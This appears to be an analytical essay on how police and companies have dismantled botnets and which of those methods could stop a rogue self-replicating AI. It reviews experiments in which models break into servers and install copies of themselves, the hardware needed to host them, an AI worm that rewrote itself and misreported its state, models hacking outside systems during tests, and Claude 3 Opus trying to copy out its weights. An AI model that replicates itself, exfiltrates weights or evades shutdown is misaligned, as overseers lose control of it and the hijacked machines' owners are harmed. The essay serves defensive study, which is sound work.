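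The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or send any of the owner's content. It obtained its first warrant on 28 August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and a computer could receive the command only when it contacted the server, so the FBI went back to court repeatedly. The ninth warrant expired on 3 January 2025. By then the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department.

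That was probably not all of them. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, though some computers will have changed address and been counted more than once. Stronger evidence is that after sixteen weeks the FBI was still disinfecting computers at "a consistent rate", according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*. The rate should have fallen if the FBI had been close to finishing. USB sticks may also have been causing new infections. The self-delete command removed files from the computer, but the affidavit does not mention cleaning the sticks, so a contaminated one could presumably have brought PlugX back.

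#### Gootloader

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers, some of which hosted hacked WordPress sites. Criminals used these sites to infect visitors' computers, then sold ransomware groups access to those computers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Ransomware attacks that used it had hit at least 44 American victims and caused losses of about $28.8 million, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

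The figure of 100 covers only the servers that spread the malware. Shadowserver helped to notify the owners of the computers those servers had infected. It is unclear from the announcement how the FBI tested the removal or whether the servers can be reinfected. A hacked website generally stays at risk if the attacker still has a working password. In June 2026, police in four countries urged the owners of WordPress sites they had cleaned of a different malware, SocGholish, to change their login details, according to The Canadian Press' *Global effort targeted fake computer updates tied to Russian cybercriminals* (2026). The Shadowserver Foundation counted 14,971 cleaned sites.

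### When the infected computer is abroad

A country normally needs another country's consent before its police act there, and an American warrant does not change that. Yet the FBI told the judge in the Qakbot case that computers "throughout the world" would download its file. The relays alone were in dozens of countries, far more than took part in the takedown. The warrant application does not explain what authority covered computers outside the United States.

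With PlugX, the FBI and its French partners were more careful about borders. The server first requested each infected computer's IP address and then, under the American warrants, sent the self-delete command only to computers that appeared to be in the United States. According to Moonlock's *FBI remotely wiped Chinese malware from 4,000+ U.S. computers*, Sekoia could have cleaned computers everywhere but saw too many legal problems, so it alerted the authorities in each affected country. This approach respects each country's right to decide, but it leaves the malware in place wherever the authorities do nothing. Checking IP addresses can also place a computer in the wrong country, since an IP address gives only an approximate location.

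In the Emotet case, the Americans left the contested step of replacing the malware to foreign officers. The FBI's affidavit emphasised this, and that the officers had done it on a server outside the United States. The Europeans therefore had to justify an update that changed computers around the world.

The Dutch police relied on a hacking power that took effect on 1 March 2019, according to WODC (2023), the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. They treated it as applying only within the Netherlands. Under the government's explanatory memorandum (Officiële Bekendmakingen), however, police can in some circumstances use the power on data that may be abroad, if the crime has effects in the Netherlands. But a power to enter a criminal's server doesn't obviously include a power to change the computers of that criminal's victims, in the Netherlands or elsewhere.

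The German BKA justified its part in the takedown as a way to gather evidence and identify victims. German critics considered the takedown a great success but thought the BKA had probably exceeded its powers, and they called for a legal review. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has recognised a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems since 2008, so the BKA needed a clear legal basis for changing software on people's computers.

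The BKA's argument supports the January redirection better than the April removal. Police could hardly have identified victims without redirecting the bots, but uninstalling Emotet ended the collection of evidence. A power to prevent further crimes would have been a more natural legal basis for the removal.

### What companies can do

Companies can go to court too, but the orders they get usually cover domains and servers, not victims' computers. In March 2011 Microsoft won control in court of the domains behind Rustock, a spam botnet, and of the hard drives in its command servers. In 2020 it obtained an order against TrickBot based on the federal hacking law, intellectual property law and claims for civil wrongs. Such an order can interrupt a botnet that depends on a few servers, though TrickBot recovered. Companies can also work with the police, as CrowdStrike did against Sality.

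Software makers can also change software on many people's computers, because those users have already agreed to it. In the week of the Coreflood action, Microsoft updated its malware removal tool, which then deleted Coreflood from the Windows computers of people who used the tool. This avoided the questions of consent and national borders. But the update could not reach people who had turned updates off, and malware can also turn them off, as Conficker did.

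### Objections and replies

Some objections concern damage. Even a well-tested command may meet a computer unlike any in the test, and some infected computers do important work. Coreflood had infected about 2,000 of the 14,000 computers in one hospital network. The Justice Department cited that hospital to defend its action, because pausing the malware let staff repair the damage without an emergency effort to stop further data loss. A faulty command could have seriously harmed the same hospital. There appear to be no public reports of damage from any of these operations. That is reassuring, but owners often did not know that police had changed anything, so they had little reason to connect a fault with the operation.

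American warrants have generally barred agents from copying the owner's content. The Canadian court stressed that CSIS was acting against devices rather than people, and that it would destroy any personal data it collected by accident. IP addresses still raise a privacy problem, because responders need them to find infected machines. CSIS reportedly relied on addresses it had collected without a warrant, weeks after Canada's Supreme Court ruled that people can reasonably expect their IP addresses to be private.

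Consent is harder because a warrant replaces the owner's approval with a judge's, and the judge hears only from the government. Owners find out afterwards, if at all. It is not publicly known whether CSIS ever told the Canadian owners. Police can sometimes ask first, as they did with Coreflood, but that was an easy case because the malware stayed harmless while owners decided. If police can't pause a program, it can keep doing harm while they wait for consent.

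The Electronic Frontier Foundation's unease about Coreflood looks reasonable in hindsight. Within thirteen years, American police had gone from pausing malware to deleting it without consent, and a Canadian intelligence service had obtained similar powers. Judges approved each step, usually with detailed limits supplied by the government. These safeguards work much better at home than abroad. If the FBI may change a computer in another country because it is infected, the Chinese or Russian authorities could claim the same right over American computers. Sekoia's country-by-country method is the best answer to this, though it is slow.

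### How long permission takes

Getting a judge's approval can be quick. Prosecutors filed the Coreflood complaint on 11 April 2011 and got their order the next day. FBI agents swore to the affidavits for Qakbot, the KV botnet and PlugX by telephone, which Rule 4.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows. Investigators spent most of their time finding a way into the botnets and preparing to use that access.

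| Operation | Preparation | Court approval | Changes to infected computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | German investigation from 2018, Dutch from July 2019 | Not public in detail | From 26 January 2021 |
| Qakbot | FBI investigation from 2011 | 21 August 2023 | From 25 August 2023 |
| KV botnet | Public warning about the hackers in May 2023 | 6 December 2023 | December 2023 |
| PlugX | Server found in September 2023, under police control by July 2024 | First US warrant on 28 August 2024 | In the US until 3 January 2025 |

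These dates do not show how fast police could have moved, because the FBI was not working on Qakbot full-time for twelve years and the Emotet investigators chose to wait until they could take over the whole network. But malware changes in the meantime. According to Computable, about 200 new versions of Emotet were appearing every day when the Dutch began their case in the summer of 2019.

None of the American operations used a special emergency procedure for botnets, and there does not appear to be one. Under existing rules, a judge can let agents act at night and delay notice to owners, and American law recognises exceptions to the warrant requirement in emergencies. Relying on such an exception to change thousands of computers would be risky, especially as agents can seek a warrant by telephone. *Canada's spy service received judge's OK to target malware-infected devices* (Bronskill, 2026)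 reports that CSIS waited for a warrant even though it told the court that the two botnets it was targeting posed "imminent risks".

A civil injunction is faster but covers fewer cases. The laws the government used against GameOver Zeus in 2014 allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception, and a botnet may involve neither. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill that would have extended these laws to botnets that damage at least 100 computers in a year.

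A rogue AI could raise a more basic legal problem, because Rule 41(b)(6)(B) requires an investigation into a crime, usually that of knowingly sending damaging code. If an AI had spread without anyone directing it, prosecutors might struggle to show that a person had committed that crime. They could probably investigate whoever had released or run the AI, but no court appears to have considered the question, and responders might have to argue it for the first time during an emergency.

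## What would a rogue AI need in order to run on hijacked machines?

The operators of Emotet and Qakbot needed only room for a small program, a way to restart it and an internet connection on each computer they infected. A rogue AI would also need somewhere to run its model, and what it needed from the hijacked machines would depend on where the model ran.

In arrangement A, the model runs on its developer's computers or on a commercial service, and hijacked machines only carry out its actions. In arrangement B, the model runs on a few powerful servers and directs many weak machines. In arrangement C, every host runs a full copy of the model.

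| Arrangement | What a hijacked machine must provide | What a machine can do if it loses contact |
|---|---|---|
| A: model at a company | An internet connection | Nothing new, like a bot without orders |
| B: model on a few servers | For most machines, an internet connection. For the servers, specialised chips | A weak machine can do nothing new, but a server can carry on |
| C: full copy on every host | Enough memory and computing power for the whole model | Carry on alone |

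An AI in arrangement A depends on a company that can switch it off. It could stay out of control only while the company hasn't noticed it or can't tell its activity from that of ordinary customers. Arrangement B resembles Qakbot, whose ordinary bots depended on a few rented servers, except that a model would issue the commands. Arrangement C is what people usually picture when they talk about self-replicating AI, and it has by far the highest hardware requirements.

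### The size of a copy

A model with 27 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, fills 54 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter. Sending that file over a connection of 100 megabits per second, or 12.5 million bytes per second, takes 72 minutes. A botnet program of 3 megabytes would take about a quarter of a second.

Many home connections upload data much more slowly than they download it, and a copy sent from one home to another can travel no faster than the sender's upload speed. The last column of the table assumes an upload speed of 20 megabits per second.

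| What the new host receives | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small botnet program | 3 MB | 0.24 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 27 billion parameters at two bytes each | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 6 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger open model | 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes | 13 hours 13 minutes |

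If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, the new host can download them from a public site such as Hugging Face instead of copying them from the old host. In experiments by Air and colleagues, some agents did this unprompted after working out that the model they were supposed to copy was available there.

To run at a useful speed, the model also has to fit in the memory of a suitable chip, with some space left over for its computations. A 54 GB model needs a data-centre chip such as Nvidia's 80 GB A100. Compressed to 13.5 GB, the same model fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, though compression usually makes its output somewhat worse. An AI with money might not need to hijack a server, since renting an A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month.

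The strongest commercial models would be harder to copy and run. Their developers generally don't publish their size, but a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second and would fill thirteen 80 GB chips. The weights are also secret, so such a model would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself anywhere. For now, arrangement C is mainly a concern with smaller open-weight models.

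### Which infected computers could be hosts?

Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable chips, but they give no figure. There doesn't seem to be a figure for infected home computers either, though practically none of them could run the 54 GB version at a useful speed. The compressed version would need a good graphics card, which a neglected office laptop is unlikely to have.

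Even a small share of a large botnet could be many hosts. If 1 percent of the 700,000 computers the FBI linked to Qakbot had such a card, they could hold 7,000 copies. The same share of Sality's 15,000 machines could hold 150. The 1 percent is only a guess, but the comparison suggests that a botnet's size would matter as much as the quality of its machines.

A graphics card isn't strictly necessary either. For the Anthropic study by Zhou and Freeman, researchers bought fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and ran a model of 26 billion parameters across them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, or 21 minutes for a page of 500 tokens. This is too slow to be useful to a criminal who wants a chatbot, but an AI with nobody waiting for its replies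 might manage with it if it stayed undiscovered for long enough.

The TV boxes don't quite fit arrangement C, because they split one copy of the model among them. If an owner unplugged one box, the whole group would presumably stop until another box took over its part. Such a copy would need little computing power from each box but would be easy to interrupt.

The alternative is to put a much smaller model on each device. Saxton tried this on the computer that controls the lights in his house, which has 4 GB of memory. The model had one billion parameters, compressed into a 768 MB file. It followed the three rules he gave it, but also tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices and didn't exist. One evening's test by one person is weak evidence, but a model that makes this kind of mistake with three household devices would probably have little success breaking into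 other people's computers.

Somewhat larger models are closer to being able to spread. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests, and reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman treat this result as an upper bound because the devices required no login.

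Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. There appear to be no public reports of one doing so yet. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a replicator to be slow, taking days to double, whereas copying between data-centre servers took Air and colleagues less than an hour.

### The first tests, in 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute divides autonomous replication into four capabilities: obtaining resources, getting the AI's weights out of where they are stored, installing itself on new computers, and staying there. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, measured these separately. According to Air and colleagues, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds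 on only 7 percent of its attempts at a task has about a 50 percent chance of solving it within ten tries.

In the same year, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves completely, and 11 produced a working copy. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70 percent of its attempts. But the researchers had given the systems direct access to the target machine, so the systems did not have to hack anything.

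The Fudan and RepliBench results conflict less than they seem to, because RepliBench also tested steps that the Fudan team left out, such as obtaining the resources to run on. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) treats them as conflicting evidence, judging autonomous replication "weakly plausible" on the Fudan results and "weakly implausible" on RepliBench. The review is right that neither study showed an AI sustaining itself against realistic obstacles. But both used models that are now well over a year old, and later experiments have combined more of the steps.

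### Breaking in and copying in one go

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, had each model break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy responded to a prompt. Many models refused some runs, so the paper's success rates exclude refusals. The last column of the table includes them.

| Model doing the work | Successes | Runs without refusal | Success rate | Success rate with refusals counted as failures |
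|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 25 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 47 | 0% | 0% |

The rate without refusals is probably the better guide to what a rogue AI could do, since a rogue AI would have no reason to refuse and anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

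The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than copies of themselves, because the Claude and GPT weights stay with their developers. The 81 percent therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one. That could matter in a real incident, because an AI in arrangement A might leave behind copies of a different model that would keep running after the developer had switched off the original AI.

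Older Claude models could break into a computer far more reliably than they could get a working copy running on it. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 copies. Most of the improvement was in ordinary system administration: moving an enormous file, installing the software to run it and getting it to respond. Botnet operators never had to do much of this, because their programs were small and ran on nearly any Windows computer.

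#### Four servers in four countries

The team also set up a chain of rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a data-centre chip. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian server and then left it alone. It broke into the American server and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

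This was a single chain. At the main test's 33 percent success rate, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts, if the steps were independent. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the second step succeeded in 9 percent of runs and the third in 6 percent. The chain shows that a copy can make another copy without help, but most chains would have failed early. An AI that could keep retrying would need only some of them to work.

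The targets were also much easier than real ones. The researchers built each website with one simple weakness and no defences, and stored login details where real sites rarely keep them. They gave the model the address of its target, and every target had a suitable chip. A rogue AI would have to find such servers itself, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

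Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, also pointed to the deliberately placed weaknesses and knew of nobody who had done this "in the wild" with models running on the hacked machines themselves. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about a rogue AI acting on its own. A criminal who deliberately released a self-replicating AI could still lose control of it, as some people who wrote ordinary worms have.

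The newest model in the Palisade tests came out in March 2026. Companies have released stronger models since, but there doesn't seem to be a public repeat of the experiment with them. Given how much the Claude models improved between May 2025 and February 2026, it would be surprising if the newest models did worse at this, unless they refused more often.

### A worm that shares its servers

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested something close to arrangement B. They built a worm that used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. On a machine with such a chip, the worm could install the model. On any other machine, it installed only the attack program, which sent its queries to a machine that had the model.

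The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. Five represented servers with suitable chips, and the rest included Windows and Linux computers and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human intervention. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The paper reports the 23.1 machines as 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure probably comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified.

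Only 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. The worm still spread because its copies kept retrying machines that earlier copies had failed to enter. With access to published descriptions, it also exploited three weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. Ordinary worms such as Conficker could use only the methods their authors had built in.

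Several features of the experiment helped the worm:

- Every machine had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus or other active defences.
- The researchers had written tools to handle much of the work of installing the worm, because the model kept making errors when it tried to do this alone.
- In the main runs, the model ran on the researchers' own pool of chips, even after the worm had captured a machine that was supposed to have one.

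The researchers separately tested installing the model on real chips, which worked in 22 of 32 attempts. But because the main runs used the shared pool, they don't show how many weak machines a single captured server could direct. That number would largely determine how an AI in arrangement B could grow. The simulated network also had one suitable server for about every six other machines, probably a far higher proportion than an AI would find among home computers and routers.

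Guan and colleagues say the worm has no single point of failure, since a machine that loses its server can switch to another. That is true as long as one server survives. If all the servers were lost, the weak machines would still have an attack program but no model to direct it. An AI in arrangement B would therefore be harder to shut down than a botnet with one command server, but much easier than an AI in arrangement C.

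The worm sometimes rewrote its own program without being told to when an attack or an installation failed, so the researchers could no longer trust what it reported about itself and had to check each machine independently. Sality's protocol had barely changed in twenty years, which gave CrowdStrike a fixed target. If a program changes itself, the copy that responders have studied might no longer match the ones they are trying to remove.

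### What has happened outside the laboratory

The publicly known cases are mostly forms of arrangement A. TrendAI Research's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who ran a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic through Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets its AI model carry out tasks on a computer. In March 2026 antivirus software and firewalls were blocking his connection to the clinic's computers, so he told the AI to move the operation to a new server. The AI had the server running six minutes later. All the information it needed was in three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes, roughly a ten-millionth the size of a 27-billion-parameter model.

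The files could be so small because Google was running the model. They contained instructions for an AI that could already write and install the rest. A criminal can keep a file like that anywhere or pass it to a friend, so seizing a server would not destroy what is needed to set up another. Emotet's developers could likewise rebuild from a surviving copy of their source code, but they needed the skill to use it.

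Six minutes overstates how quickly such a botnet could recover from a takedown. The new server started with no bots connected, and the last of them returned 2 hours and 40 minutes after the criminal's first instruction, partly because he took a break. He was also moving the botnet from a server that still worked, rather than recovering from a seizure, and both servers were receiving traffic over the same route. If police had controlled that route, the AI could have built a new server just as fast, but the server would probably have had no bots.

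A person was also in charge throughout. The criminal set the goals, and the AI did nearly all the technical work. When he asked it for a program that would spread itself across a network, it refused, and he moved on to something else. TrendAI Research is probably right that this way of working will become more common, but the case is evidence of what criminals can do with an AI and tells us little about what an AI would do without a criminal directing it.

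Other incidents involved less human direction. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached outside systems, but the models still ran at OpenAI. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says two testing organisations then reported further cases from the same month. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, documented 19 actions involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had tried to break into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, sometimes successfully.

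Those models were apparently trying to finish a task rather than to spread. In the Palisade and worm experiments, the researchers had told the AI to replicate. Air and colleagues note that by the end of 2025 the institute had not seen models spontaneously attempt to replicate themselves in its evaluations, although success on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents suggesting that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, tried to copy out its weights in at least 35 percent of trials. So an AI can acquire a motive to escape under particular conditions, but there is little evidence that current models have a lasting one. An AI pursuing some other goal might still take over machines because they were useful.

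In October 2026 there was also an agent that looked for exposed models, which other people run and have left open to strangers. An AI that succeeded in using them would not have to move 54 GB or find a machine with the right chip. It would be in much the same position as one in arrangement A, except that its model would run on computers with many different owners, most of whom would not know they were hosting the AI.

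## Which takedown methods would work against a rogue AI?

Botnet takedowns worked mainly because infected computers needed something from elsewhere, such as orders, updates or the addresses of other bots. Hijacked machines would still need these if the AI's model ran at a company (arrangement A), and most hijacked machines would if it ran on a few powerful servers (arrangement B). If every host ran a full copy of the model (arrangement C), each could operate without them. Responders would then depend much more on the companies that supply computers, internet connections and software, and on how hard it is to hide a large model.

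### Cutting off communication

Sinkholing works only if a bot does little without instructions and defenders can redirect it when it tries to fetch them. Both could be true in arrangement A. If a rogue AI at a company controlled a clinic's computers through a server, defenders could redirect the computers' traffic and leave them idle. The AI would keep running and could look for other machines, so sinkholing would only protect the victims while responders got the company to switch the AI off.

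In arrangement B, defenders could redirect the traffic between the weak machines and the servers. An overview of the worm research, published on the research team's blog, CleverHans, shows machines with little computing power sending "reasoning queries" to hijacked machines with suitable chips. If those queries went to a sinkhole instead, the weak machines would be idle, but the servers would keep running. Defenders would have to redirect the traffic to every server at about the same time, or the weak machines would switch to one they could still reach.

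In arrangement C, a sinkhole could stop copies from sharing what they had learned, but each copy would continue by itself. If 150 copies exchanged messages through one server and police seized it, the police would face 150 separate programs, each with everything it had learned up to that day. The seizure might still be worthwhile, because the server's records could show where the copies were.

Copies of a rogue AI that work together need a communication channel, and it may be an unexpected one. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board. Blocking known command servers would not have closed that channel. But a wiki's owner can delete the messages, and investigators can usually read the page history. Responders might learn more by watching such a page for a while before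 closing it, much as the Dutch police watched Emotet's servers before acting.

Some rogue AIs might not coordinate at all. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Ortutay that OpenAI's agents communicated because their training had rewarded it.

False peer-list entries worked against Sality because its bots accepted any machine that followed the protocol, and the protocol had barely changed in twenty years. They might work in arrangement B if the weak machines used a fixed routine to find their servers. But the worm that Guan and colleagues built sometimes rewrote its own program, so a method that worked against one copy might not work against the next. In arrangement C, false entries could only isolate the copies from one another.

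### Making the software remove itself

Police uninstalled Emotet and Qakbot through the channels their operators used for updates. The infected computers downloaded and ran the police file because the malware accepted commands from anyone who controlled the right server or keys.

The weak machines in arrangements A and B might well run software that obeys in the same way. In arrangement B, for example, the attack program acts on the model's replies, so responders who took over a server could presumably reply with an instruction to stop. A full copy in arrangement C gets its instructions from the model on its own machine. That model could read and ignore a message from police posing as another copy.

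The AI's refusal would matter less if responders already had access to the computer. An operating system can force a program to stop, and an administrator can delete the weights like any other file.

Computers running a rogue AI might be harder to access than those infected with Qakbot. Most Qakbot computers were behind routers that blocked incoming connections, but the FBI could clean them because they kept connecting to servers for instructions. A home computer running a full copy of an AI might be behind the same kind of router and never connect to a server the police control. Responders would then need help from the owner, the internet provider or the maker of the operating system.

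### Exploiting a fault

In 2022, a bug in its own software shut down KmsdBot, a botnet that mined cryptocurrency and flooded websites with traffic. KmsdBot exploited weak login details to enter machines through SSH, a standard way of logging in remotely. *Accidentally Crashing a Botnet* (Cashdollar, 2022) describes how researchers at Akamai, an internet security company, modified a captured copy to take orders from a computer in their laboratory. While testing it, they noticed that the real botnet had stopped attacking.

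In the last command KmsdBot received, someone had mistakenly left out the space between the target website's address and the port number, which identifies a service on the website's computer. KmsdBot did not check commands for mistakes, so it tried to read a part of the command that was not there and crashed. The researchers sent the same command to their own copy, which crashed too. KmsdBot could not restart after a crash, so its operators would have had to reinfect the machines one by one.

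Cashdollar's post is inconsistent about who crashed KmsdBot. The summary says the botnet's authors did, but a later passage says "we rendered it useless". The botnet's authors more likely crashed it, because Akamai was testing its copy of the bot in a closed environment.

To do the same thing on purpose, responders would need a fault that most of the machines shared and a way to send the input that triggered it. Copies of an AI would often share faults, since they would run the same model, probably with the same supporting software. Unlike ordinary malware, language models also sometimes follow instructions hidden in text they read (prompt injection), so responders could in principle plant text telling an AI to stop. There seems to be no public test of this against a self-replicating AI. The results would probably be uneven, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different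 occasions.

A crash may not last long, either, because another copy of the AI could break into the machine again. Legitimate users also run much of the same supporting software, so an attack on it could damage innocent systems. Police would presumably need the same kind of legal authority to cause a crash as to run an uninstaller.

### Seizing servers

Seizing servers works when a botnet depends on a few machines that the authorities can reach. Of the three arrangements, B fits that description best. Suppose an AI runs on 20 servers and directs 5,000 weak machines. If police seize 19 of the servers, all 5,000 machines could in principle switch to the last one. Each would get about a twentieth as much of the model's time as before, so the AI would be much slower, but it could still look for new servers.

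In arrangement C every host is a server, and the servers may be anywhere. The replication experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade left working copies in four countries. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports the group's view that shutting down an AI spread like this would be a "jurisdictional nightmare". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly told Ortutay that responders could shut a model down "here and there" while it appears in Russia, out of their reach. He does not expect this soon, because few places can host the strongest models.

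National borders would slow the police down, but many of the hijacked servers would have owners who wanted to help. Qakbot's operators rented servers from companies that ignored complaints. The owner of a hijacked server, by contrast, would be losing the use of an expensive chip (an A100 rents for $24 to $48 a day) and could switch the server off without a court order, whatever country it was in. Responders would need time to find the owner and explain the problem, but they would not have to overcome a hosting company's resistance.

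### Arrests and money

An arrest ends a botnet only if the botnet depends on the person arrested, as 911 S5 apparently depended on YunHe Wang. A rogue AI might not depend on anyone. Air and colleagues distinguish an AI that replicates on its own initiative from one that people release deliberately. They think state-linked groups and criminals both have reasons to release one, for example to keep access to a network while its owners try to remove them.

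If somebody had released the AI, arresting them would stop them from repairing it, paying for it or releasing another. The arrest could also give investigators the original program and a list of the first machines it ran on. But copies in arrangement C would keep running, so the arrest would mainly help responders find those copies.

Freezing money could do more, especially against an AI that rents its computers. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, told Ortutay that an escaped AI might obtain money such as bitcoin to acquire more hardware. The $8.6 million in cryptocurrency that the FBI seized from the Qakbot group would rent 500 A100 chips for one to two years. Without the money, the AI would lose its rented servers when the prepaid period ended, but not any machines it had hijacked, because it was not paying for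 those.

People on AI safety forums disagree about how easy it would be to keep a rogue AI from renting computers. Some think crime is hard to stop but payments for computing power are comparatively easy to block. Others reply that many companies rent out machines with several data-centre chips, and that the AI would need only one careless supplier. Both arguments seem right at different scales. An AI could probably rent a few servers under a false name, but renting thousands would attract the suppliers' attention.

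### What cloud and internet providers can do

A provider can act without a suspect and without relying on the malware to respond, but it has to recognise the AI's activity and be willing to stop it.

In arrangement A, the provider is the company running the model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that an AI botnet needs models and computing power, which puts it on "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider can monitor how people use its model and cut off their access. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases where people misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, so a provider can detect at least some misuse. The report can't show how many cases Anthropic missed.

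A company may also fail to notice an AI running on its own computers. The evaluation group METR has studied whether AIs could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, meaning copies or agents that run without the company's permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that AIs might do this because training rewards them for solving a problem by whatever means they can find. Because the company owns the hardware, it could stop the AI quickly once it knew.

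One provider's action might also just move the problem elsewhere. According to Sabin, Anthropic saw some criminals switch to open models after its safeguards hindered them. The Alignment Forum post *Personality self-replicators* considers agents that would copy their "personality" rather than a model's weights. The files would be small, and an agent could presumably use them with another company's model. To stop such an agent, companies would have to share what they knew about it, much as the registries shared information about Conficker's domain names.

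In arrangements B and C, cloud companies could switch off the servers that an AI rented from them or hijacked from their customers. They know who is paying for each machine and can often see how heavily it is being used. Aguirre worries that the customer may be the AI, or somebody who doesn't know the AI is there. The customer's records would look normal in either case, so the cloud company would need a tip from someone else, such as a list of addresses from a sinkhole or a complaint from a victim.

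*Personality self-replicators* also points to a project that claims to offer hosting without any central company in control. The paper says the project is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version could appear within a year. Such a network would have no company that responders could ask to switch off a machine, so they would have to find the machine's owner, as they do with a hijacked home computer.

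Internet providers have less control over the AI itself. Cutting off an infected home would leave a full copy running, but that copy could no longer attack other computers or send them its weights. The household would also lose its connection, which gives the owner a good reason to deal with the infection. But providers can act only for their own customers, which is why Lumen's blocking did not stop Qakbot.

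A public site that hosts open weights could also help, because if a new copy of the AI downloaded its model there, the site's records might show the hijacked computer's address. Many legitimate users would have downloaded the same file, so responders would have to compare the records with other evidence. Removing the file would stop new downloads from that site but wouldn't affect copies that were already running.

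### What operating-system and antivirus makers can do

A removal tool like the one Microsoft used against Coreflood would be one of the few ways to reach many hosts in arrangement C at once. The tool runs on the host, so it would work even if the AI never made contact or followed instructions. However, the computer must still receive updates, and the tool must be able to reliably tell the AI from legitimate software.

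An AI's weights could make it easier to recognise than ordinary malware. Emotet's developers could keep disguising a small program in new versions, but a model's weights take up many gigabytes and must be stored on the hijacked computer or on others it works with. However, a tool that deleted every copy of a popular open model would destroy the work of people who had installed it on purpose. The tool would have to look for other signs, such as an attack program running alongside the model, and the AI could change those signs by rewriting its program.

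Different hosts would get very different levels of protection:

- Home computers with good graphics cards mostly run Windows, and many receive updates and antivirus checks automatically.
- Companies usually manage their own servers, so an antivirus maker can supply a detection rule but may have to wait for an administrator to act on it.
- Off-brand television boxes, like those that Zhou and Freeman tested, and old routers, like those in the KV botnet, may get no updates at all.

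Security updates would help prevent new infections, but less than they do with an ordinary worm. Conficker's spread depended heavily on one flaw in Windows, so installing the fix gave good protection. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes malware that uses AI to make decisions human hackers used to make. Such malware can look for another weakness when an update closes the one it was using, though updates would still leave it with fewer ways in.

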